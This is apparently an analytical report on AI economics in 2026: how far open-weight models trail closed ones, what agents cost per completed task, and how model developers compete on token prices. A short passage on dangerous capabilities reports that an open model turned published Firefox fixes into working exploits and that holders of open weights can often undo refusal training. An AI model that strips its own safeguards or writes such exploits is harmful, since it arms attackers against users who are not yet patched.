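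American open models are further behind than Chinese ones. Raschka calculates that Amazon's Ergo, the best of them, was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. If that is the cost per attempt, Claude costs between seven and eight times as much as Ergo per completed task. The saving doesn't help customers whose tasks only Claude can do.

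### Why the lag may be longer than it looks

In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the recent trend in Artificial Analysis' main index and found that open-weight models' lag behind the leaders would reach zero on 3 December 2026, a result he did not believe. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate tests, he found that the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

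Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, for example by training it on thousands of similar questions, and sometimes the test questions themselves end up in the training data. If an open model is really eight months behind, but tuning adds as many points as the leaders gain in four months, the measured lag is four months. Leading developers can tune their models too, so tuning makes the measured lag shorter than the real one only if followers do more of it, or if it improves their models less on real work.

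Less familiar tests tend to give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that it scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

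The lag of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, depended on the test. On Artificial Analysis' index, it matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that on 70 short hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

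Tuning could explain this pattern, but long tasks may just be harder to catch up on. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan, and it regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was between 6 and 10 months for most of the year. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both agencies can be right, since a model can match the leader from four months ago and still trail the current one.

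When an open model catches up, the price drops sharply. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed similarly on the short tasks, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the actual costs may have differed.

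The lag is longer for models that people can run at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trailed the leaders by a year or less. That finding dates from August 2025 and relies partly on familiar public tests, so tuning models to those tests may have shortened the measured lag here too.

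| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Aug 2025 | Models for one consumer graphics card, four measures | up to 12 |
| Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 tests | just under 5 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Sept 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Sept 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
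| Barry | Oct 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | General index | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

Open-weight models trail the leading models by roughly three to five months on general tests and four to seven months on hacking. Nobody has measured the lag on the ordinary work that businesses pay for.

### How followers catch up

As Pilz, Heim and Brown point out, better chips and methods help both followers (the access effect) and leaders (the performance effect). A simple version of their model gives a prediction for the lag. Suppose that performance depends only on effective computation:

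effective computation = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of methods

If every developer has the same chips and methods, and all their budgets grow at the same rate, a follower reaches the leader's current level after:

lag in years = ln(leader's spending / follower's spending) / ln(annual growth factor of effective computation)

The lag stays constant over time at any steady rate of improvement, as long as the ratio of the follower's budget to the leader's also stays the same. A faster rate shortens the lag in months, but the follower still has the same fraction of the leader's effective computation at any given moment.

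According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. If training to a fixed level gets 4.1 to 8.2 times cheaper each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should lag by 13 to 20 months. If everyone's budget also tripled each year, the lag would be 9 to 11 months. A four-month lag would require effective computation to grow a thousandfold a year. Followers are evidently catching up faster than their budgets alone would allow.

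Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. If methods improve sixfold a year, they would have cut the operations needed by a factor of about 2.3 in that time, leaving a factor of almost 5 unexplained. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, though, and may be too high.

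Published research explains some of the difference. Followers can also learn from what the leaders' products do. Once OpenAI showed that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length, rivals knew the approach worked and could concentrate on reproducing it. Leaders also have to pay for the experiments that fail.

Distillation probably explains much of the rest. A strong model may have needed a long and expensive search to learn how to solve a problem, but a follower can train its own model on the worked solution. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, argues that distillation shortens the last, costly stage of turning a strong base model into one close to the frontier. The firm also credits the Chinese companies with excellent researchers, substantial computing power and good models of their own. A follower needs those too, because a weak model can learn to imitate the style of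 an answer without learning to solve new problems.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. They divide the history of language models into three eras: scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading developer pulls ahead with an advance, and others then work out how it did so. Using tests suited to each era, they found that open models matched the era's first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. But three eras give only two such comparisons, and by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, the leaders have usually released better ones.

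### What could lengthen the lag

Leading developers want to restrict distillation. They can block suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning from customers. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies also want the government to regulate distillation by Chinese developers. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive but not to stop it. A distiller can spread its requests over many accounts, and people also post the models' answers online.

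Chip controls also limit Chinese developers' access to computing power. These developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (2026) in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

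Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the leaders as before. If an open developer releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind at release, the average lag is five months, because the lag grows from two months to eight before the next release. With a release every twelve months, the average is eight. Other open developers would fill part of the gap, but the leading ones are mostly Chinese, so the same rule could slow several of them at once.

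Closed developers may also withhold their best models. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Followers can't distil these models without being able to query them. The published lag could still get shorter, because it compares open models only with the best closed models on sale. If a leader used a model internally for six months before selling it, the actual lag would be six months longer than the published one.

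The open lag also depends on whether developers keep releasing weights. Meta, whose leaked model started the excitement about open models in 2023, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, 3.5 points more than the open Kimi K2.6, which came out twelve days later. Had Meta released the weights, the open lag that month would have been about two months instead of five. Alibaba has also kept some of its stronger Qwen models closed. But OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, and Amazon has now released one called Ergo. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

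Developers can hold weights back for safety reasons, as Z.ai did when it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly done so before, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

### What the lag means for dangerous capabilities

The performance effect suggests that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to build a model with a dangerous skill, and the access effect suggests that many others will have the skill later. Pilz and colleagues therefore want the leaders to test their models for such skills and share what they find, so that governments can prepare defences before the skills spread. The lag is the time available for this. AISI puts it at four to seven months and describes it as a short window for defenders.

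Defenders may need longer than that. Epoch AI's list includes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. This worked for six releases, for about $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model can watch for this kind of use and ban the customer, but once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy that nobody monitors. AISI also notes that people with the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse such requests.

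Laws that limit training computation also become less effective as models need less of it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an agreement in which governments would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations and monitor large clusters of chips. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today and that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

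| Annual factor | Operations needed after three years | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 15 weeks on 1,000 H100s |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 2 weeks on one H100 |

Inspectors could still look for large clusters in the first case, but in the second they would have to find individual chips. The high estimate includes help from stronger models' outputs, so it overstates how much training methods have improved. It may still be the more relevant figure for a threshold, because someone evading the law could use those outputs too.

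Governments could lower the threshold each year, but that would catch more and more harmless projects. Barnett would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would be hard to enforce and would also hold back useful work. His strongest argument for acting early is that a release can't be undone. A leading model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

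### How well the image analogy worked

Willison's comparison has held up well. People started experimenting with language models as soon as they had the weights, and companies now give away models that are better than any for sale a year earlier.

Sernau was right that secrets would leak and that small models would improve enormously. Google followed his advice and released the weights of its small Gemma models. But he was wrong about who would catch up with the leaders. Stable Diffusion needed only 6.9 gigabytes of memory, so hobbyists could run and adapt a model close to the best. The open language models that stay near the leaders are more than a hundred times that size. Companies with thousands of chips train them from scratch, which Sernau's memo described as the hard path. LoRA made these models easier to customise, but the big gains came from expensive training runs, which Sernau had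 expected cheap adjustments to existing models to outpace.

He also expected open models to pass the closed ones, but they haven't. In December 2026, as in 2023, the most capable language model comes from a closed developer. Open language models do lag by less than open image models, which inspired his prediction and trail the closed ones by about ten months.

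## What AI agents cost per completed task

An image generator finishes its job in one short computation. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and at each one the model reads what has happened so far, chooses an action, and calls a tool such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Cheaper tokens lower the cost of a finished job only if extra tokens, failed attempts and supervision don't cancel out the saving. This matters more than it did in 2023 because long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that run models for customers, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test of AI chips by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

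### How an agent's bill adds up

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software sends it the whole conversation again at every step. The conversation includes the instructions, everything the model has written, and everything its tools have returned. If it starts at s tokens and grows by a tokens per step, then over n steps:

total input = n × s + a × n × (n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. A hypothetical agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step, the model writes 300 tokens and the tools return another 700. Over 100 steps, the model writes 30,000 tokens but reads 5.95 million.

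Caching makes most of that reading cheap. For each token it reads, a model computes numbers that are used again when it processes later tokens. The provider can store these numbers instead of recomputing them at each step. The buyer then pays the full input price for each piece of text once, and the much lower cache-read price every time after that. The table uses Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, which are $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. It leaves out any charge for writing text to the cache.

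| Steps | Input tokens | Bill without cache | Bill with cache | Cache reads as share of tokens | Cache reads as share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 390,000 | $1.68 | $0.31 | 91% | 23% |
| 100 | 5.95 million | $24.40 | $2.20 | 98% | 53% |
| 400 | 83.8 million | $337.60 | $20.71 | 99% | 81% |

Caching cuts the bill for the 100-step job by a factor of 11. Rereading then costs a twentieth as much, but the amount of it still grows with the square of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 400 multiplies the cached bill by more than nine.

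The last two columns matter for a widely useful estimate. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, writes that cache reads make up 96% to 99% of "total token expenditure" when agents write code. He means dollars, because he goes on to conclude that a 75% cut in the cache-read price makes a model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. The figure fits tokens much better. His example is Claude Fable 5, which cost $10 for input, $50 for output and $1 for cache reads. If 98% of the tokens are cache reads, 1% are new input and 1% are output, then an average million tokens costs:

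$0.98 (cache reads) + $0.10 (new input) + $0.50 (output) = $1.58

Cache reads are then 62% of the bill, and cutting their price by 75% saves about 47% of the total. Even if the model wrote nothing, cache reads would have to be more than 99.5% of the tokens to make up 96% of the bill at those prices. A very long session with short steps could get close to that. For most sessions, cutting the cache-read price, which many buyers never look at, seems more likely to save around half the bill than three quarters.

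The saving depends on how often the cache works. A provider may delete the stored numbers while the agent waits for a slow tool, and a change near the start of the conversation makes everything stored after it useless. Woolf puts the hit rate at 90% to 100%, and Quilici and colleagues measured more than 95% on coding sessions. Their data should be realistic, since SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes them as real sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose to share. With a perfect cache, the 100-step job costs $2.20. If the provider has to process 5% of the old text again at full price, the job costs $3.31, and at 10% the cost doubles to $4.42.

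Developers can also keep the conversation short. Splitting the 400-step job into ten separate conversations of 40 steps would cut the input from 83.8 million tokens to 11.8 million, if no part depends on the results of the others. An agent can also replace old text with a summary, but the summary may omit a detail the agent needs later.

### The same job at different 2026 prices

This table shows the cost of the 100-step job at list prices that Woolf collected. It assumes that every model takes the same steps and uses the same number of tokens, though in practice these would differ between models.

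| Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Job without cache | Job with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $1 | $61.00 | $8.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $61.00 | $4.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $30.50 | $4.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $24.40 | $2.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $12.20 | $1.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.61 | $0.084 |
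| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 | $0.84 | $0.040 |

The cache-read price can change which model is cheapest. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna is cheaper than DeepSeek V4 Flash without a cache, but with one, DeepSeek's model completes the task for less than half of Luna's price.

It also means that the usual price series are a poor measure of what agents cost. Zhu, for example, blends three parts input with one part output and leaves out caching. On that blend Opus 5.5 costs $8 per million tokens, but the average for the agent in the table is 37 cents, because it reads about 200 tokens for each one it writes and nearly all the tokens it reads are cached. The blended price of Fable didn't change between versions 5 and 5.1, while the cost of this job halved. Gundlach and colleagues collected only input and output prices, so their series probably misses such cuts too. In this respect,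 agent work got cheaper in 2026 faster than the standard measures show.

### Whether longer outputs make the cost permanent

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each token, and newer models may use more. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025 by the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, argued that they will have to. It examined reinforcement learning (RL), which was used to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In one example, RL improved a model's answers somewhat at a fixed length. It also enabled the model to use about 30 times as many tokens productively, and most of the gain came from that extra length.

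These two kinds of gain have very different costs. The first reasoning models needed only about 1% more training computation than the models they started from. But if the headline results need 30 times as much inference, a customer who wants those results pays for that extra inference on every request. A developer can spread the cost of training over more customers, but each new customer adds to the total cost of inference.

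Ord then compared the gains from more inference and more RL training, using charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since RL training produced about half the gain, getting from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much RL. As a rule of thumb, Ord says that using ten times as much RL has about the same effect as using three times as many tokens.

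Scaling up RL was still cheap while RL was a tiny part of training. Going from o1 to o3 took about ten times as much RL, which on Ord's illustrative figures would have raised the total training bill by about 9%. It stops being cheap when RL costs as much as the rest of training, as it apparently did for xAI's Grok 4 by July 2025. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on training, half of it on RL, and spends $1 billion on serving the model. Ten times as much RL would cost another $450 million, while tripling the tokens would cost another $2 billion, so RL is still the cheaper option. The next tenfold increase in RL would cost another $4.5 billion. From then on, longer outputs are the cheaper way to improve, and their cost recurs with every use.

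Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He accepted much of Ord's argument, including that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs, but disagreed that the cost burden lasts. Ord had looked at models that were the best available at release, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability drops quickly afterwards through distillation, cheaper serving and shorter reasoning.

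Denain's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so a nearly ninefold drop in tokens was only about a threefold drop in cost. Over eight months, that converts to:

3^(12/8) = about 5.2 per year

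This is at the low end of Denain's overall estimate of a 5- to 10-fold annual fall. If a difficult programming job costs $50,000 when an agent can first do it, the price two years later is $500 if it falls 10-fold a year, which is Denain's own illustration, and $2,000 if it falls 5-fold.

He also gives reasons why the fall might slow down or be partly an illusion. Models below some size may not work well as general agents, however their developers train them. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle. They also tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a cheap model may appear to have caught up but still fail on messier work. All three problems are worse for agents than for exam questions, because one odd mistake in the middle of a long job can ruin everything that follows.

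Denain thinks the evidence on RL itself is too thin to support the factor of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart, and Ord had few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one set of experiments, at a much smaller scale than o1, performance rose more than twice as steeply with extra computation under a newer RL method as under an older one.

Ord is mostly describing the price of the newest capability in the months after it appears, while Denain is mostly describing the price of the same capability a year or two later. A company that wants the best agent available this month should budget for Ord's prices, and one that can wait should budget for Denain's, with some allowance for brittle models.

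### Agents' cost compared with human wages

Rising costs might not matter if agents are doing longer jobs, because longer jobs also cost more when people do them. Ord therefore asked what agents cost per hour of human work replaced, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model can complete it half the time. If horizons and costs both triple each year, agents stay equally competitive with people. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become what Ord calls "the Formula 1 of AI performance", impressive but too expensive for ordinary use.

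Ord used a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows as its budget per task increases. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives an hourly cost. A model's sweet spot is the point on its curve where this cost is lowest. Beyond it, returns diminish until spending more barely extends the horizon.

| | Hourly cost on Ord's method |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 |
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 |
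| Grok 4, where its curve flattens | $13 |
| GPT-5, tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5, tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 |
| o3, tasks of 1.5 hours | $350 |

Extending GPT-5's time horizon from 45 minutes to 2 hours raises the budget per task from about $10 to $240. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but noted that the chart covered few models and that METR seemed to have estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of the unusually expensive o1.

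A later reanalysis of METR's data on individual runs reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of each model's successful runs with what a person would cost, using only tasks close to the model's horizon (about 95 minutes to two and a half hours for a model with a two-hour horizon). For current frontier models, the typical ratio is about 3%, or $3.60 for work that would take a $120-an-hour engineer one hour. The ratio did not rise across successive frontier models as their horizons grew from minutes to hours.

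The two results differ because they measure cost differently. Ord's budget is the most the agent may spend on any one task, and few tasks use all of it. Suppose an agent usually spends $1 on a two-hour task and $10 on a four-hour one. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures at all task lengths, so the agent may need some successes on four-hour tasks to reach a two-hour horizon. The budget must then be $10, and Ord's method gives $10 / 2, or $5 an hour, although the agent usually does two-hour tasks for 50 cents an hour. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. His figures are 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs. Because the errors are so large and variable, his figures can't show much of a trend either.

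The reanalysis also estimates how fast horizons would have grown if buyers had limited their spending. The affordable horizon is the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending limit. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months after 2024, both with no limit and with limits from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost. At the tightest limit, an agent could spend only $7.50 on a job for which a person would charge $240. That limit rules out some expensive models, but enough cheaper ones remain to sustain the trend.

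This is better evidence than Ord's about cost relative to people, since it uses the spending on each run and includes more and newer models. The 3% figure is rougher than the trend, because METR's data often give only total tokens, so the cost must be estimated from list prices. Ord was right that the cost in dollars grows. At a constant 3% of human cost, a horizon that doubles every three months makes the longest job the best agent can complete 16 times as expensive each year.

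Longer tasks can't explain every rise in cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year on fixed tests, where the questions don't get longer. Buyers paid more for the same questions in return for more correct answers.

### What successful runs leave out

Counting only successful runs hides two things. Buyers pay for failures too, and a failed run can cost more than a successful one because the agent keeps trying until it runs out of budget. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, then on average:

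cost per success = cost of a successful run + cost of a failed run × (1 − p) / p

If a successful run costs $4 and a failed run costs $12, each completed task costs $16 at a success rate of one half. At a success rate of one fifth, it costs $52, thirteen times the cost of a successful run alone. In METR's data, including failures noticeably raised the ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive. It made little difference for most other models, and the ratios still had no upward trend.

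The second problem is selection bias, because models succeed on only a few of the longest tasks, and those are probably easy for their length. The ratios in METR's data fall as successful tasks get longer, which would be strange if the sample were representative. If a company gave an agent all its eight-hour jobs, most would cost more than the ones in the data or never get done.

The spending limit deals with part of this. If a buyer stops every attempt at 1/32 of the human cost and half of the attempts succeed, a finished task can't cost more than 1/16 of the human cost on average, including failures. Like the simpler cost-per-success formula, this calculation assumes attempts are independent and the buyer can tell which ones succeeded.

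Failures become much more expensive beyond the horizon. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, builds a simple model, which she later revised, on Ord's earlier idea that an agent's reliability has a half-life. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task, its chance of success halves with each additional half-life of length. Cost per success then grows exponentially with length, while human cost grows in proportion to it:

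cost per success / human cost = cost of one attempt / human cost × 2^(length / half-life)

If an agent's attempt costs 3% of a person's wage for the same task, a completed task costs 6% of that wage at one half-life, the task length at which half of attempts succeed. At five half-lives, only one attempt in 32 succeeds, and the cost rises to 96%. An agent with a half-life of two hours is therefore cheaper than a person for tasks of up to about ten hours. Making every attempt ten times cheaper would raise that limit to about 17 hours, while doubling the half-life instead would raise it to about 20.

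Stakenborg concludes that lower prices can't move the limit much and that reliability matters most. An increase from 10 hours to 17 is not trivial, and on Denain's faster estimate prices fall tenfold in about a year. But a buyer would need well over a hundred attempts to get one 17-hour task done, and someone would have to identify the attempt that succeeded.

### Cost per task and computing capacity in 2026

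Direct measurements of cost per task in 2026 don't establish how fast it is falling. CatalystNeuro estimates that the cost falls about 30-fold a year and reports that the decline is speeding up. Zhu's per-task data were too uncertain to show whether the cost fell at all, and they include only output tokens, which make up half a percent of the tokens in the 100-step job above.

The 13-fold annual fall in cost that Roodman and Bye report comes from exam questions, mathematics problems and games, so it doesn't apply directly to agents. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, is closer to agent work, but the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues for that test was so uncertain that costs may not have fallen at all. Woolf considers Anthropic's Opus 5.5 a better model than Opus 5, which came out two months earlier, and estimates that it costs 40% to 60% less to use. On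 the invented 100-step job, the saving is 48%.

Hardware for agents has also improved faster than the usual measure of chips suggests. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with a new index of how well each chip runs models to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a standard measure of computing power, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

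The two can differ because long conversations require more additional memory traffic than arithmetic. Suppose a model has 80 gigabytes of weights and serves 50 customers at once. Each read of the weights produces one token for each customer, so each customer's share is 1.6 gigabytes. If the stored numbers for each token of conversation take up 50 kilobytes, a 200,000-token conversation adds 10 gigabytes. The chips must also read this data for every new token, and customers can't share it. Serving many customers at once, called batching, is the best way to make ordinary chat cheap, but it therefore saves much less on a long agent session. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accordingly includes memory and the links between chips in the index, as well as arithmetic.

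More capacity lowers prices only if demand grows more slowly than supply. Epoch AI expects demand to grow faster than supply if current trends continue, causing a shortage that is worst for agents' long conversations. Buyers who insist on frontier models would then pay more, and everyone else would move to smaller ones. Epoch AI doesn't think those users would have worse models than they do now, because small models are improving fast enough to match today's frontier models soon.

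### Costs outside the token price

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Mira distinguished the price of "cognition" from the price of trust. The price of trust includes retries, the software around the model, the program that verifies its work, and the person who approves the result before it affects anything real. Mira expected this price to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

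A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an agent uses $2.20 in tokens and 50 cents in tool charges on each attempt at a four-hour job, and half its attempts succeed. An engineer paid $120 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt. The company has also spent $20,000 connecting the agent to its systems, or $20 per job if the agent completes 1,000 jobs.

| Cost per finished job | Today | Tokens 13 times cheaper | Success rate of 80%, tokens at today's price |
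|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $4.40 | $0.34 | $2.75 |
| Tools | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.63 |
| Checking | $60.00 | $60.00 | $37.50 |
| Integration | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Total | $85.40 | $81.34 | $60.88 |

A year of price falls at Roodman and Bye's rate would save this company about 5%. An agent that succeeded more often would save it 29%, even if token prices stayed the same. The job is still cheap compared with the $480 cost of four hours of the engineer's time, but hardly any of the remaining cost comes from using the model. Such a company should be willing to pay several times as much per token for a more reliable agent.

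Checking an agent's work costs little when software can do it. Code can be tested automatically, which helps to explain why coding was the first large market for agents. METR also scores its tasks automatically, so its cost ratios exclude the cost of review. Carefully checking a market analysis or a legal memo can take nearly as long as doing the work, and skipping the check adds the cost of any errors that get through.

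When a person has to finish an agent's work, the cost of that person's time belongs in the agent's cost per task. Buyers can't leave this cost out yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's capability index.

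An agent's tools run on ordinary processors, and the expensive AI chips may have to wait while code compiles or a web search runs. Swain (2026), in *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design*, reports that researchers at Microsoft and the University of Texas found such bottlenecks in multi-step work, which conventional servers handle inefficiently. A company that buys tokens doesn't see this idle time on its bill, but it does pay for any machines that run its agents' tools. A company that hosts an open-weight model itself pays for those machines and for the idle AI chips.

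The integration cost per job depends mostly on volume. If the company had only 50 jobs, the same $20,000 would add $400 to each, and hiring a person would be about as cheap as using the agent, regardless of token prices.

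## How buyers and sellers of language models behave

Tokens may be a small part of what a buyer spends on a finished job, but they are most of what a developer sells. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from customers who paid per token, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Whether developers lose pricing power as tokens get cheaper depends on whether buyers treat rival models as interchangeable.

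### Identical products and ranked ones

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out that even two sellers of identical products, competing on price, will undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of supplying each unit. Suppose two companies sell identical models that cost $2 per million tokens to serve. If one charges $5, the other can charge $4.99 and take every customer. The first then charges $4.98, and the undercutting stops only at $2, below which a seller loses money on each token. The cost of training doesn't stop it sooner, because the developer has already spent that money and can't get it back by turning a customer away. At $2, neither company earns anything towards its training bill.

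In such a market a developer can recover its training cost only while nobody else has an equal model. If it spends $1 billion on a model and a rival matches it six months later, it must earn:

$1,000 million / 6 months = about $167 million a month above the cost of serving

To recover the $1 billion cost of training a model during a six-month lead over competitors, a developer must earn about $167 million a month after serving costs. If serving takes 40% of revenue, this requires sales of about $278 million a month. With a three-month lead, the model would have to earn twice as much each month. A developer that trains a new $1 billion model every six months needs the $167 million every month for as long as it stays in business, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

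Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in 1982 how sellers can avoid this fate if their products differ in quality. Everyone may agree which model is better, but some buyers care about it more than others. The best model can then charge a premium to the buyers who care most, while the second-best serves the rest. In a textbook version with two sellers and equal serving costs, the prices above serving cost are:

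price of the best = 2H × (H − L) / (4H − L)

price of the second-best = L × (H − L) / (4H − L)

H and L are what the keenest buyer would pay for a job done by each model, and the other buyers' valuations are spread evenly from there down to zero. This is what happens as the second-best model catches up with a best model worth $100 a job:

| Second-best model is worth | Best model charges above cost | Second-best charges above cost |
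|---|---|---|
| $50 | $28.57 | $7.14 |
| $90 | $6.45 | $2.90 |
| $99 | $0.66 | $0.33 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 |

The last row is Bertrand's result. The premium is roughly proportional to the gap in quality, so a leader can lose most of its premium while still being the best. But a small gap on a benchmark may matter a lot to a buyer if the better model finishes a job that the other can't.

Both theories assume that sellers can serve every customer. Francis Edgeworth objected in the 1890s that a seller that can't serve its rival's customers has little reason to undercut the rival's price, so even identical products can sell well above cost. His objection matters for the 2026 evidence because computing power was scarce that year.

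### Price cuts from June to November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices several times in the second half of 2026. The table lists prices per million input and output tokens for five product lines, taken from Woolf's dated list and the two companies' price pages. The last column shows what the 100-step agent job from the previous section, which consists mostly of cache reads, would cost at each line's prices, excluding the charge for writing to the cache.

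| Line | First price | Latest price | Fall in output price | Fall for the agent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | $10 / $50 (June) | $8 / $40 (November) | 20% | 62% |
| OpenAI's Astra | $10 / $50 (September) | $8 / $40 (November) | 20% | 48% |
| Anthropic's Opus | $5 / $25 (July) | $4 / $20 (September) | 20% | 48% |
| OpenAI's Sol | $5 / $30 (June) | $2 / $10 (September) | 67% | 75% |
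| OpenAI's Luna | $1 / $6 (June) | $0.10 / $0.50 (September) | 92% | 90% |

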